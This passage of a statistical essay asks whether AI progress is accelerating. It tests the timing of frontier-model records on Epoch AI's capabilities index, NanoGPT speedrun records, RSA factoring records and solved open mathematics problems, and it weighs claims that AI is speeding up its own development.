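| 20 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| 40 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 11.8 |

With progress of 14 points a year, quadrupling the number of releases from 10 to 40 a year adds only 28% to the number of records. With 40 releases a year, doubling the speed of progress adds 84%. So the number of records is a better measure of progress than the number of releases, at least when scores vary this much.

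The advantage disappears if each release is reliably better than the last. With s at 0.2, increasing releases from 10 to 40 a year raises the number of records from 10 to 33. A lab that splits one upgrade into four small ones would set more than three times as many records.

The observed records look more like the first case. The table compares them with launches by Segreto's seven labs under the main counting rule.

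| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to August 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launches | 11 | 25 | 38 | 33 |
| ECI records after GPT-4 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Share of launches that set a record | 0% | 24% | 18% | 12% |

The pace of launches roughly doubled between 2024 and 2026, to about 54 a year. Records stayed at six or seven a year, so most of the extra launches didn't set one. The formula gives a similarly flat record rate. We chose s to match the number of records, but the rate would barely rise for any s near 2.

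### GPT-4's year at the top

Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on February 29, 2024. Another 17 models led between then and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* presented this partly as a sign of much fiercer competition, with the lead changing hands 17 times. But only nine of the 17 records in the September version of the table moved the lead from one lab to another, while in the other eight OpenAI overtook its own model.

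The median lead of seven weeks doesn't depend on the order of the long and short leads, so it can't show that records are speeding up. The Laplace test takes that order into account. On September 2, 2026, the window that opened with GPT-4 was 1,268 days long. At a constant rate, the average record would fall around day 634, with a standard deviation of 89 days. In Epoch AI's table, the average is day 789, so the test statistic U is 1.75, with a one-sided p-value of 4%.

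Nearly all of this comes from GPT-4's long lead. If we start counting at Claude 3 Opus, there are 16 later records in 916 days. Their average date is only a week after the midpoint of that period, and U falls to 0.10. The first three records after Claude 3 Opus came 40, 34 and 38 days apart. The last three before September 2026 came slightly more slowly, at 28, 49 and 47 days apart.

Both starting points bias the test. Starting at an exceptional model usually gives a long first gap, while starting just after the longest gap removes the best evidence of a rise. If 17 records fell at random in the 1,268 days, the chance that the first took at least 352 days would be 0.4%, and the chance of a gap at least that long somewhere in the window would be 7%. The 0.4% figure is appropriate only if we had a reason to start at GPT-4 that was unrelated to how long it led.

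Epoch AI did have another reason, which is that it has little data on earlier models. Based on provisional scores for models from before 2023, it thinks it unlikely that any of them led for as long as GPT-4. If so, GPT-4's year-long lead was an exception, and leads have not been steadily shortening since a slow early period.

An exceptional model naturally leads for longer. The two largest jumps after GPT-4 were by o1-mini and o1, at 6.6 and 6.0 points, and they were followed by the two longest leads in the September table, 96 and 104 days. (That version dates o1's successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, six days later than the version behind the 98-day figure.)

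A U of 0.10 doesn't show that the rate stayed constant either. With 16 records, the 95% interval for the growth rate runs from roughly halving to doubling each year, so it includes the 83% annual growth in Segreto's releases.

The test could also miss a real change. According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier rose by 6 points per year until the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, and by 14 points per year afterwards. The formula above predicts that such a change would roughly double the record rate. There were four records in the 548 days between GPT-4 and o1-mini, the first reasoning model to set a record, and 12 in the next 720 days. The rate was 2.3 times as high in the second period, close to the prediction. But if the rate had been constant, a split at least this uneven would happen 11% of the time.

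### The records of autumn 2026

The September table has no scores for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, or GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3. Epoch AI scores a model only once the model has results on at least four benchmarks, so the latest records are always missing for a while.

In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put Astra at 166, Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Fable 5.1 therefore almost certainly set a record and held it for two days. On October 23, Mantell and Stewart (2026) listed Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both at 169 in *The Epoch Brief*. Because the scores are rounded, we can't tell whether Opus 5.5 set a record or fell just short.

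Claude Fable 5.2 set the next clear record. It came out on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, gives it a score of 174. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes those two models as the top two on the ECI, so GPT-6.2 Astra may have set another record on November 17.

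That makes three records in the autumn, or five if Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra both count. The table shows the Laplace statistic for each case, assuming that no other model took the lead before the end of November.

| Records included | Number after GPT-4 | U from GPT-4 | U from Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| September table, to September 2 | 17 | 1.75 | 0.10 |
| The same, with Fable 5.1 added | 18 | 2.11 | 0.52 |
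| To November 30, three in autumn | 20 | 2.12 | 0.56 |
| To November 30, five in autumn | 22 | 2.72 | 1.22 |

Adding one record on the second-to-last day of the window lowers the one-sided p-value from 4% to under 2%, and including all five autumn records lowers it to 0.3%. But if the test starts from Claude 3 Opus, the p-value is 29% with three autumn records and 11% with five.

These last two figures understate the evidence, because records since Claude 3 Opus have been more regular than Poisson events. The gaps between them have a coefficient of variation of 0.5 to 0.6. The Lewis–Robinson test divides the Laplace statistic by this coefficient, which gives 1.1 with three autumn records and 2.1 with five. With five, the p-value is about 2%, so records might have sped up even if we set GPT-4's long lead aside. But that result depends on counting both doubtful records. The p-value is about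 5% with only one of them and 14% with neither.

### Records decided by a fraction of a point

GPT-5 Pro set a record in October 2025 with a score of 150.29, compared with 150.00 for GPT-5. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5 Pro runs from 148.9 to 152.5, so the two could easily be in the opposite order. The September table gives an interval for 15 of the 17 records, and for ten of those 15, the previous leader's score lies inside the new leader's interval.

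Overlap with an interval is only a rough check on whether one model is better than another. Models are often scored on the same benchmarks, so some of the error affects both scores and cancels in the difference. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduces a version of the index that allows direct comparisons between models. In its analysis of leads, Epoch AI counted any increase as a change at the top, and acknowledged that several leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted.

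The scores of old models also change. Epoch AI estimates benchmark difficulty and model capability together, so a new result for one model can shift the scores of others. Only the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150) are fixed.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro appear to have swapped places twice in one summer. In mid-June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken the lead, 161 points to 160. A version of the data that included GLM-5.2, released on June 16, had GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.29 to 161.00. By September 1, Fable 5 was ahead again, 162.48 to 161.71.

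The June and September versions both have 17 leaders after GPT-4. But the last leader is GPT-5.5 Pro in June and Fable 5 in September, so at least one other model must have lost its record in between. If we remove Fable 5 from the September list, U falls from 1.75 to 1.43 and the p-value rises from 4% to 8%. A change of less than a point in one score is enough to move the p-value across the usual 5% threshold.

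GPT-4's long lead is just as sensitive to small changes in the data. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 125.98 in the September table, only 0.21 points below GPT-4. If GPT-4 Turbo had scored slightly higher and the table had correctly dated it to November 6, 2023 instead of January 2024, GPT-4 would have led for 237 days instead of 352, and U would be 1.45.

Later revisions make this more than a hypothetical problem. GPT-4 scores 122 in Globaia's chart of the November data, down from 126 in September. GPT-4 Turbo would now take the record in 2023 unless its score fell by nearly as much. The new Bayesian method may explain the drop. The LessWrong user Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new scores depend on how an analyst adjusts perfect benchmark scores. On the S-shaped curves that the ECI uses, a perfect score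 would imply infinite capability, so the analyst has to replace it with a slightly lower one.

These changes also mean that we can't measure the latest jump by comparing scores published at different times. Astra went from 166 in Lee's analysis to 169 in October, although it was the same model. Part of the rise to Fable 5.2's 174 could also come from the revision.

Errors in scores can hide real records as well as add false ones. A model whose score is too high is more likely to take the lead, and is then harder to beat. Claude Opus 4.6 missed a record by 0.09 points in February 2026, and Claude Opus 5 missed one by 0.9 in July. If the leaders' scores were slightly too high, these were real records that the table doesn't show.

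The best way to allow for all this is to repeat the test on many plausible versions of the scores. Epoch AI already has 500, which it made by refitting the index to resampled data to calculate its intervals. An analyst could list the records in each version and compute U for each list. If U stayed above 1.64 in nearly all of them, measurement error would not be a serious objection. Until someone does this, the p-value of 4% is too precise, because it was calculated as if the list of records were known.

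### The best of many tries

Labs can also test several versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4.

Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, about the size of the error on a recent ECI score. The highest of the 27 scores would be about 4 points too high on average. No model raised the ECI record by that much between o1's release in December 2024 and September 2026. With three variants, the highest score would still be 1.7 points too high on average.

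Such testing doesn't keep producing extra records if every lab does a constant amount of it. It inflates all the scores by a similar amount, so the gaps between them stay the same. Labs would have to keep increasing the number of variants to raise each new model's score by luck alone.

With Gumbel variation, that increase would look exactly like progress. The best of m equally good attempts follows the same distribution as a single attempt, shifted upward by

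$$s\ln m$$

With s at 2, each tripling of the number of private variants adds 2.2 points. A lab that tripled the number before every release would produce the same record dates as one whose models improved by 2.2 points per release, so no test on the dates could tell the two labs apart. Counts of the variants each lab tried could distinguish them, as could scores from an evaluator who tested every released model once.

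The ECI is less exposed to results selected by labs than a leaderboard that accepts private submissions, because Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards. Epoch AI acknowledges that labs can still optimize for particular benchmarks, and says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively.

According to the news site Aigazine, Epoch AI changed the index to use each model's best result across settings such as the amount of reasoning. This is a reasonable measure of what a model can do at its best, but it gives a model with five effort settings more chances at a high score than a model with one. The number of settings has also grown since 2023.

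OpenAI's Pro versions, which are higher-effort versions sold as separate models, set five of the 17 records. Excluding them removes only two records, those of o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, and lowers U to 1.5. In the other three cases, the standard version launched on the same day would have set the record instead.

Choosing among indexes also gives a model many tries at a record, and with enough indexes, most flagship launches can set a record on at least one. GPT-6 Astra led the ECI, but it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points below Fable 5.1 (*Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Rankings also vary by subject within the ECI. Lee found that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but its score of 164 on the software engineering version was below Fable 5.1's 167.

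The trend differs between indexes even more than the individual records do. Keenable also tracked 27 models that took the lead on another index, temperature2. The average of recent gaps between records on that index fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 by July 2026. On the ECI, the average of the last five gaps fell from 58 days to 48 and then 41. The temperature2 gaps suggest a ninefold acceleration in 2025 followed by a partial reversal, while the ECI gaps show a slow decline that chance could explain.

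### Counting only large jumps

We can make records less fragile by counting a release only if it scores at least d points above the last release that counted. Small steps still add up until they reach the threshold, so a d-point upgrade split into four releases adds only one to the count. If the frontier rises by v points a year, the number of counted jumps can't stay above v/d a year, however often labs release models.

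| Minimum jump in points | Records after GPT-4 | U from GPT-4 | U from Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any increase | 17 | 1.75 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 13 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The results in the September table are much the same at every threshold. There is weak evidence of a rise if we start at GPT-4 and none if we start at Claude 3 Opus. So the small records neither hide nor create the trend.

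The results are still fragile with these thresholds, however, because small score differences decide which models qualify. With a minimum of 2 points, GPT-5.2 Pro qualifies by 0.01 and Gemini 2.5 Pro misses by 0.04. With a minimum of 3, GPT-5 misses by 0.06, so GPT-5 Pro counts in its place. The rule was meant to remove trivial records, but here it counts the smallest one as a major jump and drops GPT-5, which made most of the gain.

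We would need a larger threshold to be fairly sure that each jump is real. If two scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, their difference has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and a one-sided 5% test requires a lead of about 4.7 points. The required lead would be smaller if the two models shared some of their errors. But a threshold of 5 points leaves only five events in three and a half years, far too few to detect a doubling of the rate.

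Large single jumps are rarer still. Only o1-mini and o1 raised the ECI record by more than 4 points at once. In *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) found that record improvements in speedrunning, where players try to finish a video game as fast as possible, followed a power law. They applied the same model to machine-learning benchmarks and concluded that sudden large improvements were unlikely, though they couldn't rule them out.

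A high threshold also discards most of the information in the scores. When d is large, the count mainly measures how many points the frontier has climbed. A line fitted to the scores measures that directly, without making an event depend on a difference of 0.01.

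## Do efficiency milestones and solved problems come faster?

To count efficiency milestones, we fix a level of performance in advance and record each date when someone reaches it with less time, compute or money than before. Renaming a model or staggering its launch can't add to this count. Lists of unsolved problems have a similar advantage, because each problem can be solved only once.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

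The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that Keller Jordan runs in the code repository *Modded-NanoGPT*, has the most detailed public log of this kind. Contestants race to train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls to 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text. The contest started from AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which took 45 minutes to reach that loss.

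Contestants can change almost anything except the text and a few compiler settings. Because the loss varies from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target.

The log dates each record up to October 24, 2025. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists every record time since January 2025, without dates, and adds a new record of 6.7 seconds from October 28, 2026. Together the two lists contain 92 improvements on the original 45 minutes. Other sources date two of the later records. ClassicLarry (2026), in *New Record*, brought the time to 99.3 seconds on January 20, 2026, and *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) reported 81.2 seconds on May 27.

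| Period | Records | Records per 90 days | Best time at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 to June 30, 2024 | 1 | 3 | 31.4 minutes |
| July to September 2024 | 0 | 0 | 31.4 minutes |
| October to December 2024 | 15 | 15 | 3.57 minutes |
| January to March 2025 | 4 | 4 | 2.93 minutes |
| April to June 2025 | 3 | 3 | 2.97 minutes |
| July to September 2025 | 15 | 15 | 2.45 minutes |
| October 1, 2025 to January 20, 2026 | 23 | 18 | 1.66 minutes |
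| January 21 to May 27, 2026 | 20 | 14 | 1.35 minutes |
| May 28 to October 28, 2026 | 11 | 6 | 6.7 seconds |

If we spread the undated records evenly within their periods, the Laplace statistic for the whole log is about 2.3, with a one-sided p-value of 1%. But the records come in bursts. The gaps between the 40 records with exact dates have a coefficient of variation of 2.0, twice that of a Poisson process. Dividing the Laplace statistic by this coefficient, as in the Lewis–Robinson test, lowers it to about 1.1 and raises the p-value to 13%.

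The log contains little evidence of a lasting rise. The rate of new records peaked around the end of 2025 and had fallen to about a third of its peak by mid-2026.

The number of records is also a poor guide to how much faster training became. The last quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025 had 15 records each, but those in 2024 cut the training time by 89% and those in 2025 by 17%. The average gain per record dropped from 13.5% to 1.3%. The 11 records after May 2026 cut the time by 92%, although records were arriving more slowly than at any time in over a year.

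Most of that came from the last two records. The first lowered the time from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds by combining at least six changes, including a new optimizer, lower-precision arithmetic and a shallower network. Its creators could presumably have submitted some of those changes separately, as others had done with gains of a few tenths of a second. So even with a fixed target, people can gain extra records by splitting an improvement into parts, though not by renaming a model.

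### What moves the number of records

A few people can determine how often records are set, which a Poisson model does not account for. Jordan contributed to 8 of the 15 records in the last quarter of 2024, and the contributor classiclarryd set 8 of that quarter's 15 in the third quarter of 2025. Between these bursts the log has a gap of 118 days, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that the record time stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025.

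New participants also bring existing ideas. The Chinese company Caiyun Technology set two records in 2026 with designs it had presented at a machine-learning conference in 2024 and 2025, according to 钛媒体. The record dates therefore reflect when Caiyun joined the contest more than when it made the discoveries. Each record can also take more work as the obvious gains run out. *modded nanoGPT WR* describes trying a couple of dozen variants, most of which made training worse, for a gain of 0.6 seconds.

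The rules also changed after the 21st entry in the log, when the organizers began timing ten steps they had previously excluded from the timing and banned a slow compiler option. With these changes and a newer version of the software, the same code took 3.01 minutes instead of 2.93. The next three entries, at 2.99, 2.98 and 2.97 minutes, count as records only because of this re-timing.

Those three entries also appear to have missed the target loss. Contestants who change only the software, not the learning method, don't have to prove that they still reach it. The contributor who set entry 24 ran the tests anyway and found that entries 23 and 24 had an average loss of 3.281, just above the limit. Entries 22 and 25 probably missed it as well. Jordan let all four stand because one of Jordan's own changes had probably caused the error. Removing them would leave no records between January 26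 and July 13, 2025.

The hardware has stayed the same, but three records came from new versions of PyTorch, the software most contestants use for training, without any change to the model.

Four of the log's first 77 entries are credited to an AI agent working with a person, starting with one from the company Hiverge in September 2025. This probably undercounts AI's contribution, since people who use a coding assistant don't have to mention it.

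A separate track of the speedrun better shows what agents can do alone. It counts training steps instead of time, and contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect describes letting Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work on this track for two weeks in spring 2026. The agents made about 10,000 training runs, and the better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

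The agents succeeded mostly by tuning and combining methods that people had already published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. People then moved ahead again. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models. The best, Claude Fable 5, took 2,726 steps and closed 82% of the gap to the human record, which is about 2,600 steps based on these figures.

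Agents can therefore multiply the number of attempts, which should produce more small records. But records on the main track became rarer in the months after Prime Intellect's experiment. Either few people used agents there, or the small gains were running out faster than agents could find them.

### Dates of each halving

We can avoid the problem of split improvements by counting the dates on which the cost of a fixed result first falls below each in a series of thresholds, where every threshold is half the previous one. This works like the minimum jump for benchmark records.

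Suppose that the cost falls exponentially from C₀ at a rate k:

$$C(t)=C_0e^{-kt}$$

The cost has halved m times when C(t) = C₀/2ᵐ, which happens at

$$t_m=\frac{m\ln 2}{k}$$

The time between one halving and the next is (ln 2)/k, whatever m is. Equally spaced halvings therefore mean steady exponential progress, even if the total fall is large. Progress is accelerating only if the spacings shrink.

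Suppose a cost initially falls at a rate that would halve it in 12 months. If that rate stays constant, every halving takes 12 months. If the rate doubles each year, the first four halvings take about 9, 6, 4.5 and 3.5 months.

The ratio between successive thresholds must be constant. With thresholds at $10, $9, $8 and so on down to $1, steady exponential progress would take over six times as long to get from $2 to $1 as from $10 to $9, so it would look like a slowdown.

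In the speedrun the hardware is fixed, so halving the time also halves the compute.

| Threshold | First time below it | Time since the previous halving |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5 minutes | October 11, 2024 | 136 days |
| 11.25 minutes | November 3, 2024 | 23 days |
| 5.6 minutes | November 19, 2024 | 16 days |
| 2.8 minutes | August 23, 2025 | 277 days |
| 1.4 minutes | January to May 2026 | 5 to 9 months |
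| 42 seconds | May to October 2026 | At most 9 months |
| 21 seconds | October 28, 2026 | At most 5 months |
| 10.5 seconds | October 28, 2026 | None |

The time between halvings lengthened and then shortened. Three halvings came within six months of the start, the next two took a year and a half, and three more came in the second half of 2026. An analyst would find a clear acceleration in data starting in November 2024, but a slowdown in data ending in the summer of 2026.

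Crossing dates can also depend on fractions of a second. The record of August 23, 2025 beat the 2.8-minute threshold (168.75 seconds, unrounded) by about 0.05 seconds. The previous record, from July 18, missed it by about a quarter of a second.

One record crossed the last two thresholds, so a test that treats them as independent events would count the same idea twice. For that record, Brunborg used the computer's idle processors to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text, showing which tokens tend to follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

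Brunborg's run may stretch the rule against changing the data. The organizers excluded a 2.77-minute run from January 2025 because it split the text into different tokens. If they also excluded Brunborg's run, the official record would be 39.9 seconds and the last two halvings would not count.

Prices can be treated the same way. In October 2024, Jordan scaled the speedrun's method up to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version, a little more than one halving. These are production costs, but the price a lab charges its customers can also fall because the lab accepts a smaller profit, so price thresholds are weaker evidence of better methods than compute thresholds.

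Halvings are also rare. A cost that halves every six months does so only seven times in three and a half years, so fitting a curve to the logarithm of the cost gives a more precise answer than testing the dates of the halvings.

### Two factoring records in 16 days

RSA numbers are products of two large primes, published as challenges to test the strength of a common kind of encryption. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu factored RSA-260, breaking a record that had stood since February 2020 (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). RSA-260 has 862 bits, and *New RSA number factored* estimates that a key of that size is about as secure as a 74-bit symmetric key. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Lu and Weis both used AI coding agents to adapt existing software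 to graphics chips.

Factoring records have come in pairs before, so a gap of 16 days after one of more than six years does not by itself show a sudden acceleration. The previous two records, RSA-240 and RSA-250, were set in December 2019 and February 2020. *Two hundred digit number factored* (2005) reports two records about a week apart in May 2005. Other gaps lasted more than a year. *Integer factorization records* lists one record in August 1999, the next in January 2002 and another in April 2003.

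From August 1999 to September 2026 there were 11 records for numbers without a special form, or one every 2.7 years on average. Three of the ten gaps lasted less than three months. If records came independently at a constant rate, the chance of three or more gaps that short would be about 5%. This is weak evidence of clustering, since we chose the three-month limit after seeing the gaps. But we would expect clustering anyway, because anyone with working software and spare machines can go on to the next number. The same team set both records in 2019–20.

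The difficulty of the numbers gives a better measure of the jump. The fastest known method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, needs an amount of work that grows roughly as

$$\exp\left[\left(\tfrac{64}{9}\right)^{1/3}(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right]$$

By this formula, RSA-896 takes about seven times as much work to factor as RSA-250. The work doubled every 2.4 years over the six and a half years between them. Between RSA-768, factored in December 2009, and RSA-250, it doubled about every 3.9 years.

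The pace therefore rose by a factor of about 1.6, far less than the two gaps suggest. Larger numbers had probably been within reach for some time before September 2026, but nobody had made the effort. AI agents may have helped mainly by reducing the effort needed, which would also explain why two people succeeded in the same month.

### Open problems in mathematics

The jump in mathematics is much larger. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. No earlier year had more than four, and fewer than 32 were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The recently resolved problems include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with internal Claude models in November 2026.

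A simple test is enough here. At the rate of the best earlier year, we would expect two solutions in six months, and the chance of 32 or more would be less than 1 in 10²⁶.

That figure assumes independent events, but solutions now arrive in batches. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the number of solutions depends partly on how many problems a lab tries. The date also reflects when OpenAI chose to publish.

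However, batches can't account for the jump. Even if the 32 solutions amounted to only eight independent events, the chance of seeing eight or more when two were expected would be about 0.1%.

How the list was drawn up matters more. If an analyst ranks problems by their mentions in recent papers, problems solved decades ago will tend to drop out, because mathematicians no longer discuss them as open. Earlier years would then seem less productive than they were. Problems solved in 2026 could also rank higher because their solutions attracted attention. The safest method is to draw up a separate list for each period being compared, ranking problems using only papers from before that period.

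ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models judge which of two is more important. Part of a larger problem can be ranked separately, so one general proof could remove several entries at once. The number of solved problems also depends on whether solving special cases counts. ProofAtlas describes 243 of its 500 problems as open but with special cases solved. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of OpenAI's 372 results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases.

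Only an extreme bias in how the list was made could account for the whole rise. If three-quarters of the 32 solutions on djbinder's list were there only because of such a bias, the remaining eight in six months would still be four times the pace of the best earlier year. The count also doesn't consist mainly of counterexamples, which might be easier for a computer to find. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

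A fixed list also has fewer unsolved problems left over time. If each of the remaining 68 problems had the same 32% chance of being solved in the next six months, we would expect about 22 solutions, almost a third fewer than before, even if AI had become no worse at mathematics. The number would fall further if the easier problems had been solved first.

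## What does a rising release rate say about AI speeding up its own development?

Ethan Mollick's post of June 19, 2026 began, "If AI self-improvement, even in a very limited way, is possible". In that case, Mollick (2026) reasoned, labs should ship models, and the products built around them, more often. This appeared to be happening at Anthropic and OpenAI, but not at any other lab. The argument has four premises:

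1. AI makes AI development at least slightly faster.
2. A lab that develops models faster will release them more often.
3. Only some labs have this advantage, so only they should speed up.
4. Anthropic and OpenAI have sped up, and the others haven't.

SwiftAlerts describes how AI could speed up its own development. Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code to write the training and testing software for the next Claude, and OpenAI uses Codex to work on Codex. A released model doesn't keep learning, so any improvement happens between releases.

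The premises about differences between labs are the weakest. The release counts didn't show that Anthropic and OpenAI had accelerated more than their rivals, and other labs can buy coding agents or build their own. Faster development doesn't necessarily lead to more releases either, because a lab that doubles its research speed could keep its old schedule and make each upgrade twice as large.

### Would a small effect show?

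Even if all four premises held, a "very limited" effect would not show up in release dates. The simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows why. In this model, capability grows through more training compute and better methods. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments, which Cotra weights equally. If AI multiplies labour by u, methods improve √u times as fast.

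Suppose also that compute and methods contributed equally to progress before AI began to help. Overall progress then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{u}}{2}$$

If the release rate rises by the same factor, the power formula for comparing two periods gives the number of releases needed to detect the rise.

| Labour multiplied by | Progress multiplied by | Releases needed in the first period |
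|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.05 | 7,000 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 400 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 78 |
| 9 | 2 | 23 |

AI that made every researcher 20% more productive would raise the release rate by only 5%, and no list of flagship models will ever be long enough for us to detect that. Segreto's counts have risen more than fourfold since 2023, far too much for such a small effect to explain, so either AI was already transforming research or most of the rise has other causes.

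### Other explanations and the likelihood ratio

SwiftAlerts acknowledges that more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often would also make releases more frequent. Todd notes that revenue pays for more compute, and revenue has grown quickly at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so if funding drives release rates, those two labs should be speeding up.

SwiftAlerts cites two other developments as evidence of self-improvement, but both are weak evidence. FlashAttention-4, software that makes better use of Nvidia's chips, is public, so it can't explain why two labs would pull ahead of the rest. Two prominent researchers, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper, also moved to OpenAI and Anthropic in the week of Mollick's post. Their moves can't have influenced earlier releases, and hiring better people is one of the ordinary explanations that don't require self-improvement.

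We can measure how much a rising release rate should change our minds with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under two explanations. Let S be the hypothesis that AI is substantially speeding up a lab's research, and O the hypothesis that only ordinary causes are at work. Then

$$\frac{P(S\mid\text{rise})}{P(O\mid\text{rise})}=\frac{P(S)}{P(O)}\times\frac{P(\text{rise}\mid S)}{P(\text{rise}\mid O)}$$

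Suppose, for illustration, that a rise has a 90% chance under S and a 60% chance under O. The chance under S is below 100% because a lab might still hold models back, and the chance under O is as high as 60% because money and smaller updates often raise the rate too. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Someone who thought S and O equally likely should then give S a probability of 60%, and someone who started at 20% should move to 27%.

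A smaller p-value for the trend barely affects this calculation, because it makes us more confident that the release rate rose but not that AI caused the rise. Moving from even odds to 90% would take a likelihood ratio of 9, so a rise would need to have only a 10% chance under ordinary causes. That is implausible when the industry's budgets are growing this fast.

### More records, smaller steps

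Progress depends on how often improvements arrive and how large they are:

$$\text{progress per year}=\text{records per year}\times\text{average gain per record}$$

Epoch AI's September 2026 table of ECI scores lets us separate the two. GPT-5, whose score is fixed at 150, is a convenient dividing point. The table below runs from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5.

| Period | New records | Records per year | Points per record | Points per year |
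|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2024 to August 7, 2025 | 5 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 14.8 |
| August 7, 2025 to June 9, 2026 | 7 | 8.4 | 1.8 | 14.9 |

Records came about 50% more often, but each was about a third smaller, so the frontier rose at the same measured speed. With so few records, chance could easily explain the higher frequency (one-sided p = 0.34). Given the possible errors in the scores of o1-mini and Fable 5, the true speeds could differ by as much as five or six points a year in either direction.

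Under the main counting rule, the seven labs in Segreto's study roughly doubled their release rate between 2024 and 2026, but the average launch in 2026 raised the frontier only a third as much as in 2024. The frontier rose by 0.66 points per launch in 2024, 0.33 in 2025 and 0.22 in 2026 up to August 13.

The table ends before the autumn models. In Lee's September analysis, GPT-6 Astra scored 166, 16 points more than GPT-5 had scored 392 days earlier. That is a rise of 14.9 points a year, so the slope hadn't changed on that version of the index. GPT-5, Astra and o1-mini are all OpenAI models, so by the same figures OpenAI's own best score rose no faster after GPT-5 than before it.

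Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November is above the earlier trend, but a scoring revision may explain much of the gap. The score is 24 points above GPT-5's, a rise of 19 points a year. Extending Epoch AI's September trend line gives 168 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval that ends just below 174. The revision raised Astra's score from 166 to 169 and may have raised Fable 5.2's too. If it stretched every score's distance above 150 in the same proportion, Fable 5.2 would score about 170 on Lee's version. The slope since GPT-5 would then be about 16 points a year, which is slightly steeper than before but well within the error.

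We can add the smaller steps to the illustrative example. Suppose that, if releases have become more frequent, the chance of smaller steps is 40% under S and 70% under O, because shipping smaller updates is itself one of the ordinary causes. The likelihood ratio for the smaller steps is then 0.57. Multiplying this by the earlier 1.5 gives 0.86, so the two facts together move someone who began at even odds only slightly, to a 46% probability of S.

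### The acceleration of 2024

Capabilities did accelerate, but the timing doesn't fit Mollick's argument. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested four measures of capability: the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks, a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, and the "time horizon" from the research nonprofit METR. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

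Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early part of each record, including a single straight line, an exponential and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It then checked how well each predicted later scores, mainly over the following six months, and repeated this as it added data. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the models before them, was the best choice for every measure except WeirdML V2. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast.

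These results don't depend on how often labs released models, because they also held in the daily data that Epoch AI made by joining successive records with straight lines. Four small, evenly spaced steps produce the same line as one large step.

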